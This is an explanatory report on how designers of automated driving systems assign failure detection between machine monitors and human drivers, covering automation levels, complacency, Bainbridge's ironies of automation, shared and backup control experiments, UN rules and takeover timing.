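# Designing Error Detection in Automated Driving Around the Limits of Human Operators

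## Who is expected to notice when automated driving fails

Automated driving systems steer, brake and accelerate a car for long stretches without help, but they sometimes make mistakes. For example, a system may follow the wrong lane line or discard a radar echo from a parked lorry. Many designs rely on a human operator to notice such errors and step in. The operator is usually the driver, but is sometimes a paid test driver or someone working remotely.

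The car industry grades automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). In partial automation, Level 2, the car steers and controls speed, while the driver must watch the road and correct failures at all times. In conditional automation, Level 3, the car drives itself within set conditions, such as a motorway in good weather, and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. Almost every system on sale is Level 2, including Tesla's Full Self-Driving, according to TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026). The levels describe the role a designer assigns to the driver, which may differ from what the driver does. For example, a driver may fall asleep in a Level 2 car despite being required to watch the road.

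### The four operators

The Level 2 driver has to detect everything, possibly without warning, including hazards ahead, the car's failure to respond to them, and any fault in the car itself, such as a sticking brake that drags it to the left. Newer Level 2 systems, known as Level 2+, let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways and can start a lane change unprompted. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) explains that under R171, the UN rule for such systems, the driver remains responsible and the car must monitor the driver constantly. Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free system of this kind, was in use during two fatal crashes in 2024. Drivers can easily take hands-free to mean that they don't need to watch the road. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, mention truck drivers who used Level 2 features as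 if they were Level 3 and let their attention lapse.

A Level 3 driver may answer messages or work on a laptop, but must notice a takeover request, the car's signal to resume control. The car should keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. Designers also expect the driver to feel a major mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre. The driver doesn't have to monitor for either event and only needs to be alert enough to notice it, as people notice a telephone ringing without listening for it.

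The industry has not settled whether ordinary drivers can do even this much. Some executives and outside experts told Reuters, in a report carried by TimesLIVE, that passing control back and forth is unworkable or unsafe. S&P Global reported in April 2026 that BMW was dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series and that Mercedes-Benz would probably do the same with two of its models, though it attributed this mostly to cost, weak demand and narrow operating conditions. Liability is also a concern, because the manufacturer is responsible for a Level 3 system while it is driving. Other makers are still entering the market. Ford plans a Level 3 system for 2028, and General Motors plans to start with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). China has issued a mandatory standard, due to take effect in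 July 2027, that requires a Level 3 car to monitor whether its driver is able to take over (蔺, 2026, *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*).

The safety driver is a person paid to watch the automation in a test vehicle and intervene when necessary. The task resembles the Level 2 driver's, except that the software is unfinished and the trip is partly meant to find its errors. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the safety driver as the last layer of defence, and they expect this defence to weaken as testing goes on. As the software improves, the driver gets used to not being needed. The errors left in the software are also increasingly the ones that people are bad at seeing, because engineers fix the errors that safety drivers report, and safety drivers report the ones they find easy to see.

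A remote operator works outside the vehicle, over a data link, in one of two roles. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person tells a stuck vehicle where to go while the vehicle keeps driving itself, from remote driving, in which the person takes over the whole driving task. The assistant has to detect whether the vehicle has misread the scene that prompted its request or proposed a bad path. The remote driver has to detect everything a driver in the seat would, but through cameras and with some delay. An assistant who joins only when the vehicle requests help will not be alerted to errors that the vehicle has not registered.

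### Silent failures and takeover requests

A silent failure is an automation error that the system neither detects nor warns of. For example, a Level 2 car might be travelling on a motorway at dusk where road workers have moved the lanes and left the old markings half scrubbed out. The camera locks on to an old line, which runs at a shallow angle towards the barrier. The dashboard icon stays green, and the only sign of trouble is that the car is edging left.

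Suppose a Level 3 car is in slow traffic as the rain gets heavier. When its sensors' range falls below the limit the engineers set, the car issues a takeover request, which is a chime and a message telling the driver to take the wheel. The car holds its lane while she puts down her phone. It has detected the problem, but the outcome now depends on whether she can understand the situation and act in the time left.

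In the first car, the driver has to detect the error, identify it and correct it, all in the time available from when the error occurs. Bloomfield and colleagues note that researchers have studied takeover mostly at Level 3. Drivers there may take over on request or on their own initiative, but good results with requests are little evidence that drivers will detect errors unprompted. Level 3 cars can also fail without alerting the driver, who may legitimately be reading at the time, so a Level 3 design cannot rely on the driver to catch such an error.

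For both people and warning systems, a hit is noticing a real error, a miss is failing to notice one, and a false alarm is a warning or human intervention when there is no error. A lower threshold for reacting produces more hits but also more false alarms, and this trade-off is much worse when errors are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver encounters 10,000 slightly odd moments, such as a twitch in the lane or a late brake, and only one is a dangerous error. A driver who would intervene in 90% of dangerous cases and only 1% of harmless ones is a very good detector. She will still intervene about 100 times unnecessarily, and fewer than one in a hundred of her interventions will be needed. After so many false alarms, she will probably start to ignore these odd moments.

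### Attention, workload and skill

Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in the scene, understanding it, and anticipating what happens next. Mica Endsley, the engineer whose definition most of the field uses, treats these as three levels, each depending on the one before. In the dusk example, the driver perceives the barrier and the two sets of lines, understands that the car is following the wrong set, and anticipates that it will touch the barrier in about three seconds. A driver can perceive a scene without understanding it, as often happens for a moment after looking up from a phone.

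Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Underload is a danger as well as overload, because a person with almost nothing to do drifts off or finds something else to do. The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's detection of rare events the longer they keep watch, which psychologists have measured in laboratories since the 1940s. Skill loss is slower, occurring over months or years. It affects both physical control, such as how much to steer and when, and judgement, such as recognising what kind of problem has occurred.

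Writers on automated driving often describe all of this by saying that the driver is "out of the loop". Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, found no consensus on what the phrase means. The narrower terms are more useful for design, since a remedy for lost skill won't help a driver who is looking at a phone.

### Complacency, automation bias and over-trust

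Over-trust, complacency and automation bias are often confused. Over-trust is the belief that the automation can handle situations that it cannot. Complacency is checking the automation less often than its actual reliability warrants. Automation bias is letting the automation's output, or the lack of a warning, replace one's own checking, and missing or making errors as a result.

Three drivers approaching a fire engine parked across their lane could each fail to intervene for a different reason. The first shows over-trust, believing the car will always brake for it. The second shows complacency, knowing the car might not brake but, after a year without trouble, looking up every ten seconds when every two would be sensible. The third shows automation bias. She is watching the road and can see the fire engine, but the display shows a clear lane, so she waits for the car to deal with it.

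Her mistake is an error of omission, a failure to act because the automation gave no prompt. Bloomfield and colleagues give a similar example, a driver who misses an obstacle because no alert came but would have seen it in an ordinary car. An error of commission is a wrong action taken because the automation prompted it, as when a remote operator approves a path across a closed lane because the vehicle's software proposed it. The two errors need different defences because missing warnings make omissions worse, while wrong warnings or suggestions make commissions worse. A designer who adds prompts to reduce omissions may therefore increase commissions.

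Evidence suggests that excessive trust does not explain all of operators' failures to notice errors. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a case study in health informatics in which operators remained prone to automation-induced errors even when they were vigilant, followed the instructions and said they did not trust the technology. Telling these operators to be more suspicious would not have helped them much.

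In a 2010 review of the research, psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. An operator with several things to do takes attention away from the task that the automation seems to be handling. Usually nothing bad happens, so the operator learns to give that task a little less attention the next time. The driver who did not look and the driver who looked without taking it in differ mainly in the point at which their attention lapsed. In the experiments, complacency appears mostly when people have other tasks alongside the monitoring. It affects experts as well as novices and practice does not remove it, which makes it hard to dismiss as laziness or inexperience.

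A missed error does not by itself prove that the driver was complacent. A driver who checks the automation as often as its reliability justifies will still sometimes be looking in the mirror when it fails. Accident investigators who infer complacency from the miss alone overlook this possibility.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued over forty years ago that these troubles come more from the design of the job than from the people who hold it. Her paper, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), was about chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from aircraft. She began with the designer's view that the operator is unreliable and should be removed. The designer therefore automates whatever can be automated. The operator gets the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, an arbitrary set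 that was not chosen to suit human abilities. In practice, the operator has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator can change a setting with few actions and move the process smoothly to its new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. After long enough spent watching, an experienced operator becomes inexperienced again and cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also take over when something is already wrong, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than average.

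Taking over also requires knowledge, which Bainbridge divided into two kinds. People develop long-term knowledge of how a process behaves by applying that knowledge and seeing the results, and they retrieve it well only if they use it often. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The second kind, knowledge of the current state of the process, takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been watching and has to act at once must do so with minimal information.

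Bainbridge drew on vigilance research to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms must therefore monitor for rare faults, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators write a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, operators cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, because it was installed to make them faster and better than operators can. They can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable, which is hard if human judgement was inadequate for the task in the first place.

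Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

The paper reports no experiment, and not all of it applies to cars. There is more to watch on a road than in a plant in steady state, and most of what matters is visible through the windscreen, so the half-hour figure is a poor guide to how long a Level 2 driver can monitor effectively. Most such drivers also still do some driving by hand, which should slow the loss of skill. However, drivers have much less time to respond than plant operators. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown workable where the process could be left for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening, whereas a car at 120 km/h travels 33 metres every second.

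In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) use "irony" in Bainbridge's sense, to mean a solution that increases the problem it was meant to reduce. They extend the idea to training, procedures and design, the usual remedies of human-factors engineering. Alarms and driver monitoring may carry the same risk.

### How the problems feed one another

In a car, lost awareness, badly matched workload, fading skill and excessive trust occur together and reinforce one another, though they are usually addressed separately. When the system works well, the driver has too little to do and her attention drifts. She then misses the small errors that the car makes and recovers from, so she has no evidence against her growing trust in it. As she trusts it more, she checks and intervenes less, so she gets less practice. When the system fails, her workload jumps from almost nothing to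 more than she can manage. She has to work out what the traffic is doing while steering out of practice, and correcting her own steering errors takes attention she needs for understanding the traffic.

Better automation therefore does not guarantee fewer crashes, because the risk depends on the rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the share that the driver misses. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a car makes one such error every 1,000 km and its driver misses 5% of them. That gives one uncaught error every 20,000 km. Engineers then make the car ten times more reliable, but the driver relaxes and now misses 60%. There is now an uncaught error about every 16,700 km, slightly worse than before. If she missed only 40%, the figure would be 25,000 km, a small gain from a tenfold improvement. Real miss rates may be lower, and sufficiently reliable automation will eventually reduce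 crashes whatever the driver does. But the car's reliability alone is not enough to determine how safe the car and driver are together.

A designer must decide which errors a person can be relied on to catch and what to build for the rest. Bainbridge argued that a failure that unfolds within seconds and without earlier signs needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. An attentive driver can handle errors that are slow and obvious, such as a car waiting too long at an empty junction. Most of the errors that matter in practice lie somewhere between these extremes. A good driver would probably catch them on a good day, but a designer has to write down what they are before assigning them to anyone.

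## Listing the failures and deciding who or what must detect each

Responsibility for detection has to be assigned for specific failures, because a person who easily catches one kind of automation error may be unable to catch another. The work therefore starts with a list of those failures. Each entry needs an event, the conditions in which it happens and the result if nobody acts. For example, "On an unlit motorway, the car does not register a lorry stopped across its lane and continues at 110 km/h" is specific enough for an engineer to ask what could detect it and how soon, while "perception failure" is too vague to assign.

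### Building the list

A design team can find hazards in an automated car with a simple method that chemical engineers have long used. For each thing the car has to do, the team asks what happens if the car fails to do it, does it wrongly, does it late, or does it when it shouldn't. For braking, the resulting failures are missing a lorry, placing a lorry in the wrong lane, braking too late and braking hard for a shadow. The team then repeats the questions for darkness, low sun, heavy rain, road works and worn markings. Many of the worst failures on the list occur when every part works as designed, but in a situation the designers did not foresee.

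Crash reports and test-drive logs add failures to the list that nobody had thought of. Safety drivers' reports are useful but, as Bloomfield and colleagues pointed out, skewed towards errors that people easily see. Some of the errors drivers miss can be found in logs of moments when two sensors disagreed, or when the car braked late and nobody intervened.

The team then sorts the entries, first by origin. In a perception error, the car's model of the road is wrong. In a planning error, the model is right but the decision is bad, and in a control error, the steering or brakes carry out a good decision badly. An error's origin limits what could detect it. A monitor that compares the commanded steering angle with the measured one will catch a failing steering motor, but it won't catch a car following the wrong lane line, because the two angles still match.

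Some newer systems make these categories harder to separate by using a single AI model for everything from perception to decision. Japan raised the problem in an October 2026 proposal to a UN working group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation. With such a model, engineers have limited insight into why the car acted as it did and may struggle to reproduce an error or trace its cause. They can still sort errors by what the car did on the road, but they have fewer places to put a check.

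The team should next determine whether the system can detect the failure itself. A camera covered in mud returns an image with almost no contrast, which software can test for. But a camera system that mistakes the side of a white lorry for bright sky may be working from a sharp image. That failure is silent unless another sensor's data conflicts with the camera's. The team should therefore name the measurement that would look different, and record the failure as silent if they can't name one.

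To notice an error, a driver has to see both the hazard and the car's failure to deal with it. The driver may see a stopped lorry from 300 metres away, but a car that has missed it behaves at first like a car that is about to brake. The driver can see the error only once the car should have started braking. At 110 km/h, a gentle stop has to begin about five seconds before the car would reach the lorry, and an emergency stop about two seconds before. The time budget, the interval in which someone could notice the error and still prevent harm, is therefore about three seconds.

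The severity assigned to a failure should reflect its worst credible outcome. A software error that makes the car drift slowly often ends harmlessly on a wide hard shoulder, but the same error can kill when the car is beside oncoming traffic.

### Options for covering a failure

A machine monitor is hardware or software that checks the main system or the road, such as the automatic emergency braking that European regulators already require in new cars. It needs a measurable sign of trouble, preferably from a sensor that the main system does not use. A human supervisor can catch failures nobody foresaw, because the signs don't have to be specified in advance, but only if the error is visible and develops slowly and the person is looking.

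Two other options change what the person does. In shared control, the driver and the automation steer at the same time, usually through a motor that applies gentle forces to the steering wheel. In backup control, the person drives and the machine steps in only when the person is inattentive or about to crash.

A minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop, removes the need for a person to act in time, but something still has to detect the failure and trigger the manoeuvre. The remaining option is to ban the system from operating in the conditions that cause the failure, which requires detecting those conditions. The car can enforce a ban on night driving with a clock and a light sensor, but to enforce a ban on roads with contradictory markings, it would have to recognise the markings that confuse it. Banning stretches that a map lists as road works is more practical, though this will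 miss works that began too recently to be on the map.

The table applies these options to six failures. The times are rough illustrations, at motorway speed where the failure is a motorway one.

| Failure | Origin | Can the system detect it? | Can a person see it? | Worst outcome | Time budget | First allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car misses a lorry stopped across its lane | Perception | Only if a separate sensor disagrees | The lorry, early; the missing braking, late | Death | 3 seconds | Machine monitor with its own sensor; attentive driver as second detector |
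| Slow drift along an old lane marking | Perception | Rarely | Yes, and she can feel it in the wheel | Death, beside a barrier or oncoming traffic | 5 seconds | Shared control; ban in mapped road works |
| Low sun or dirt blinds the camera | Perception | Yes, from the loss of contrast | The sun, yes; the dirt, usually not | Death, if the car carries on | Seconds to minutes | Machine monitor, then takeover request, then minimal risk manoeuvre |
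| Car changes lane into the path of a motorcycle | Planning | Rarely | Only if she checks the mirror | Death | 1 to 2 seconds | Driver makes the lane change, with machine backup |
| Steering motor cuts out in a bend | Control | Yes, commanded and measured angles differ | She feels it, if her hands are on the wheel | Death | 1 second | Machine monitor and a second motor |
| Car waits too long at an empty junction | Planning | Partly, with a timer | Yes | Delay or a minor collision from behind | Ample | Person in the car or remote operator |

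Only the failure in the last row is suitable for a person to detect alone. For the first row, the choice of detectors depends on the level of automation. A Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching, so the designer can count her as a second detector, though a weak one. A Level 3 driver may be reading, so the system needs two machine detectors for that failure or a restriction on where it operates.

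The system can detect a fully blinded camera, but partial blinding is harder to detect. As the sun gets lower, the image may for a time be good enough to pass the contrast test but too poor to show the lorry. The failure then belongs in the first row, and a designer who has filled in only the third row has not covered it.

### Shared or traded control

Most automated driving on sale uses traded control, in which the driver and the automation do the same task at different times. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished traded from shared control in 1978, and researchers still disagree about which is safer in a car. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents a debate about haptic shared control, in which the driver feels guiding forces in the steering wheel or pedal but keeps a direct connection to the car's wheels.

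Abbink argues for shared control because he thinks traded control causes the problems that Bainbridge described. Trading works in aircraft, he says, because pilots are trained and usually have time to respond, while cars reach the limits of their automation more often and amateur drivers get much less warning. A driver who shares control steers throughout, so she can feel what the automation is about to do and correct it without switching it off. Abbink accepts that she can't let go of the wheel or answer messages, but a Level 2 driver isn't supposed to do either anyway. He would trade control instead once manufacturers take responsibility for the car while the automation is active.

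His most striking evidence is a 2008 simulator experiment by Frank Flemisch and colleagues, in which the steering automation failed silently just before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those who had been supervising the automation ran off the road.

De Winter replies that shared control keeps human error in the system and offers little benefit. In one simulator study, drivers with shared steering averaged 0.074 m from the lane centre, compared with 0.087 m when steering manually, and they also drove faster, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7 km/h. The system's forces on the wheel can be too faint for a driver to tell whether it is on. If the automation starts to overtake when the driver wants to stay in the lane, they push the wheel in opposite directions, and drivers who find this unpleasant may turn the system off. He also considers a complete sensor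 failure just before a bend to be rare bad luck and a poor basis for choosing a design.

He prefers an experiment on emergency steering around a pedestrian. He uses its results to estimate the number of collisions in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. Automation alone would result in 10 collisions, shared control with strong guidance in 55, and shared control with weak guidance in 228, because a driver who shares control still has to steer the right way. He calculates that automation alone would do better even if it were right only 75% of the time.

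In the first experiment the automation has failed, while in the second it nearly always works. De Winter grants that traded control led to more collisions than shared control in the trials where the automation did nothing or steered the wrong way. Those trials resemble the rows of a failure table, since every row begins with an automation error. His calculation matters when the designer evaluates the whole design, because a feature that helps with one rare failure can do more harm than good if it weakens the automation whenever the automation is right.

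Petermeijer, the third author, thinks the choice between trading and sharing control depends on how complex the surroundings are and how early the car can warn the driver. He would trade control on a motorway if the system's limits are clear and the car can bring itself to safety. Mercedes-Benz's original Level 3 system fitted this description. It was limited to 60 km/h on specified motorway sections so that it could give ten seconds' notice. Where the limits are unclear, as in most towns, he would share control or at least keep the driver's hands near the wheel. He expects that even shared control will need to be switched off in a crowded city centre. This is a hypothesis, and few experiments have compared the two approaches directly. He also warns that drivers may have their hands on the wheel without paying attention.

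George, Suryana and colleagues, including Abbink, have since made such a comparison under silent failure in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026). They put 24 drivers in a simulator with a virtual reality headset and a force-feedback steering wheel. The car held 50 km/h on a two-way rural road while drivers, who had no pedals, overtook slower traffic. Each person drove once by hand and eight times with automation, four in each of two modes. In every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected him, and gave no warning. In the traded mode, a light force on the wheel switched the automation off, and it came back gradually once the driver had eased off for more than a second.

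Drivers reacted sooner when sharing control, by about 1.3 standard deviations, which is a large difference. Their minimum time to collision (the time left before impact if both vehicles held their course) was also longer, by about a third of a standard deviation, and their strongest push on the wheel was gentler.

These results favour Abbink, but should be read with caution. The researchers started timing in both modes when the automation began its manoeuvre. They stopped when opposing forces appeared in the shared mode, but when the driver gained authority in the traded mode, so some of the gap may come from this difference in measurement. They had also told drivers that the automation might cause collisions, and in every automated drive it made a manoeuvre that would have caused one if uncorrected. The experiment therefore tested how well people correct an error they are expecting. A driver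 who has gone a year without such an error may do much worse in either mode. George and colleagues treat the findings as preliminary, and their participants all came from one university community.

Drivers who reacted later also tended to report feeling more in control of the car, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. A designer who picked a control mode based on how in control drivers felt could therefore pick the wrong one.

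Shared control remains a sensible first choice for the slow lane drift, because the driver's hands are already on the wheel and the correction is small. It helps less with the stopped lorry if only the steering is shared. The driver would also need to work the accelerator, perhaps through a pedal that pushes back as the car closes on the vehicle ahead. If the system misses the lorry, the pedal won't push back, but the driver's foot will still be on it.

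### Backup control

In backup control, the person drives and the machine covers her lapses, which reverses the usual arrangement. Because she is driving, she has a reason to look at the road. Cabrall, Stapel, de Winter and colleagues (2020) tested the idea at Delft with 91 students on a desktop driving simulator, in *Redesigning Today’s Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*.

Every participant did a number-memory task on a laptop beside the simulator during a drive of just under three minutes. They encountered a fallen tree, with about five seconds to respond, and then a stalled motorcycle, with about two. The automation could not detect either obstacle. Two groups supervised it, one with hands off the wheel and one with a hand on. A seventh group drove without automation.

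The other four groups drove themselves, with automation as backup. In two of these groups, the automation took over the steering and gradually slowed the car whenever an eye tracker classed the driver as distracted for looking away too long. In the other two, it did so only if there was also a sign that the car was about to leave the road or hit something. Within each pair, only one group could see on the dashboard when the backup was active.

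Ten of the 13 hands-off supervisors made no response to the tree, compared with two of the 13 who kept a hand on the wheel. Two people in each group then failed to respond to the motorcycle, even though they had met the tree a minute earlier. Altogether, supervisors made no response in 16 of 52 encounters, or 31%. With backup control, the experimenter judged that drivers had not noticed or not tried to avoid the obstacle in 3 of 102 encounters, or 3%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first comes from steering and braking records and the second from the experimenter's observations.

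The collision counts are much less encouraging. There were 45 collisions in those 102 encounters with backup, and none in the 24 encounters without automation. Cabrall and colleagues attribute 37 of the 45 to artefacts. In 18, a malfunction had left the wrong party in control. In the other 19, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the automation. The malfunctions are weak evidence about backup control as an idea. The 19 are harder to dismiss, because any machine that takes control must also give it back, and a driver who looks up and sees a tree ahead needs to steer immediately.

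The extra condition for stepping in also looks less safe than the paper suggests. It cut the time under automated control from 56% to 17% without a significant increase in time spent off the road, and the researchers concluded that it did not harm safety. But the groups with the extra condition had 33 collisions in 50 encounters, compared with 12 in 52 for the groups without it. Part of this gap may result from the set-up. The groups without the condition slowed down so often that they covered 1,937 m on average, compared with 2,471 m for the other groups, and some of their drivers may never have reached the motorcycle.

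Backup control assumes that people notice obstacles when they are driving. So the experiment supports that assumption better than it supports the version of backup control it tested. For the lane change in the table, backup control would let the driver decide when to move over, and the machine would resist only if its sensors detected a motorcycle alongside. The driver must be able to overpower the machine easily, because it will sometimes be wrong.

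### When both detectors miss

Some rows of the table rely on two detectors, whose miss rates can be multiplied only if their misses are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine monitor misses 5% of stopped vehicles and the driver misses 20%. If the misses are independent, then out of 1,000 stopped vehicles the monitor misses 50 and the driver misses 10 of those 50, so 1% go undetected.

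Now suppose that the monitor misses vehicles because it is dark, and that in the dark the driver misses 60%. She misses 30 of the 50, so 3% go undetected, three times as many as before. The general rule is

undetected share = machine's miss rate × person's miss rate among the errors the machine missed.

The second factor can differ greatly from the person's overall miss rate. This driver could miss 60% of the vehicles that the monitor missed and about 18% of the others, and still average 20%. A trial that measured only her average could not distinguish the 1% design from the 3% design, so the assessor has to test her in the conditions where the monitor misses vehicles.

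By the same arithmetic, adding a mediocre detector with different weaknesses can reduce undetected failures more than improving the existing one. If engineers halve the monitor's miss rate but it still fails in the dark, the undetected share falls from 3% to 1.5%. Suppose they instead add a second monitor based on lidar, a laser scanner that supplies its own light, and it misses 20% of stopped vehicles by day and by night. If its misses are unrelated to the others, the undetected share falls to 0.6%.

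Darkness is not the only thing that can make two detectors fail together. Two software monitors that use the same camera will both fail when the lens is dirty, and two models trained on the same images may both miss an overturned lorry if the images included too few of them. Automation bias can also make the driver miss what the monitor misses, because she is less likely to brake when it gives no warning. For each row with two detectors, the team should therefore write down what could defeat both, and consider banning automated driving in any such condition that the car can recognise, such as night.

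### What UN rules require

A designer can't allocate the rows freely, because regulations fix some of the duties. R171, the UN rule that keeps the Level 2 driver responsible, has been in force since 22 September 2024, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). She is responsible for every row of the table, including the ones where she has a second or two to act. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, has criticised later additions to the assisted-driving rules. Its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* describes the main safeguard as a requirement that the driver stay "visually engaged", and argues that people become less attentive as systems become more capable. Making the driver legally responsible for a missed error doesn't make the error easier to see, so a Level 2 designer who has met the legal requirement still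 needs a detector for each row.

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a different approach for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The new rules should take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They cover systems that handle the whole driving task and require them to drive at least as well as a competent human, as WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, have its safety management audited, record safety data in the car and keep monitoring performance after sale.

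Some of these systems still need a fallback user, a person who takes over when asked. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide by a vehicle security company, explains that the car must check that she is ready before handing over control. If she isn't available or doesn't respond, the car must reach a safe and controlled state, which the rules call a mitigated risk condition. In effect, the fallback user's duty is to answer a request, so a manufacturer could not fill the stopped-lorry row by assuming that she would happen to look up.

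The handover is still under discussion. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. They consider the adopted text unclear about when a handover begins, and think someone could misread it as requiring the car to hand over whenever the user asks, whether or not the user is ready. Under their proposals, the car would reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and could take it back if the car was not being driven safely. The test for the user would change from simply touching the steering wheel to being in a position to operate the controls and showing an appropriate response. The user could look at several relevant parts of the scene instead of only one.

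Britain has raised the related question of what the car should do when it expects support from a remote operator and none comes. The October proposals already contain an answer to the equivalent problem for the fallback user in the seat. If there is too little time for a handover, the car should not attempt one and should go straight to a mitigated risk condition.

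## Checking whether a person has time to notice and act

To correct an automation error in time, a driver has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and move her hands or feet to the controls. The manoeuvre then takes time to work. An assessor should estimate the time for each step separately, because a design change usually shortens only one of them. A louder alarm, for example, helps the driver notice a problem sooner but doesn't reduce the time she needs to move her foot to the brake.

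### The arithmetic of a stopped car

Suppose a car is travelling at 33.4 m/s, about 120 km/h, and its automation has missed a stopped car in the lane, the kind of obstacle that a Ford using BlueCruise hit in San Antonio in 2024. The driver can recognise the stopped car from 150 m away. Full braking on a dry road slows her car by about 8 m/s every second, so it needs 33.4² / (2 × 8), or about 70 m, to stop. That leaves 80 m, which the car covers in 2.4 seconds. In general,

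time before full braking must begin = distance / speed − speed / (2 × deceleration).

She could easily use all of it. As an illustration, she might take 0.5 seconds to look back from the mirror, 0.8 to realise that the car ahead is stationary, 0.5 to decide to brake and 0.6 to get her foot on the pedal. If she then takes a second to build up to full braking, she loses about another half-second, and her car hits the stopped one at nearly 60 km/h.

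The calculation also assumes that she reacts to the stopped car without waiting to see whether the automation will brake. If the automation normally brakes at 3 m/s², it should start 186 m from a stopped car at 120 km/h, so if it hasn't braked by 150 m, it is already late. At 80 km/h it wouldn't start until 82 m, and until then she can't tell a failure from normal driving. The table shows the time left in each case.

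| Speed | Stopped car recognisable at | Full braking | Driver reacts to the stopped car | Driver waits for the automation to brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 100 m | 8 m/s² | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |
| 120 km/h | 150 m | 8 m/s² | 2.4 s | 2.4 s |
| 120 km/h | 200 m | 8 m/s² | 3.9 s | 3.5 s |
| 120 km/h, wet road | 150 m | 5 m/s² | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
| 100 km/h | 150 m | 8 m/s² | 3.7 s | 2.9 s |
| 80 km/h | 150 m | 8 m/s² | 5.4 s | 2.3 s |

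A driver who reacts to the stopped car gains 1.5 seconds from 50 m more visibility, and three seconds from slowing from 120 to 80 km/h. A driver who waits for the automation to brake gains little or no time from slowing down, though it makes the crash less severe. She gains more time if the automation normally brakes early and gently. At 80 km/h, a system that brakes at 2 m/s² instead of 3 should start braking 123 m from the stopped car, which leaves her 4.2 seconds instead of 2.3.

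Recordings from real roads confirm that the danger often keeps growing after the driver takes over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. They picked out 2,031 in which the driver stayed in lane and was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Half the closing conflicts took more than about two seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter took more than five.

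The 1.2 seconds depends on what the vehicle ahead does and how hard the driver needs to brake, as well as how quickly she reacts, so it is not a reaction time. But a test that stops timing when the driver first touches a control will overstate how much time she has.

### Takeover times after a request

Most research on response times concerns takeover requests. The newest meta-analysis, Sekadakis and Yannis (2025), *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time*, covers 51 studies of Level 2 and 3 automation. Takeover times were 64.7% shorter with a request alert, 14.8% shorter with a head-up display, which projects information onto the windscreen, and 14.2% longer for each additional lane. Quicker takeovers tended to involve harsher braking and steering, more weaving and somewhat more crashes. A fast response is therefore not necessarily a good one, although urgent situations may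 cause both the quick takeover and the rough driving.

Some of these results conflict with the larger meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 129 studies. Sekadakis and Yannis associate urgent requests with 36.7% longer takeover times, while Zhang and colleagues found that drivers respond faster in urgent situations. The two analyses also differ on whether traffic lengthens or shortens takeover times. A designer should not add up such percentages to predict takeover times in a new car.

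Zhang and colleagues' most useful results come from comparisons within the same experiment, where other conditions stayed constant. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to the mean takeover time. Drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Takeovers were 1.41 seconds faster when the request included a sound or vibration than when it was purely visual, though this result comes from five or fewer studies.

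Across all the studies, mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry. So a long takeover time may show only that the driver chose to take her time.

Even within a single experiment, the mean takeover time is a poor basis for a time budget because takeover times are skewed. Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but a few take much longer, and those few are the ones who crash. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) describes collisions as outliers in the distribution.

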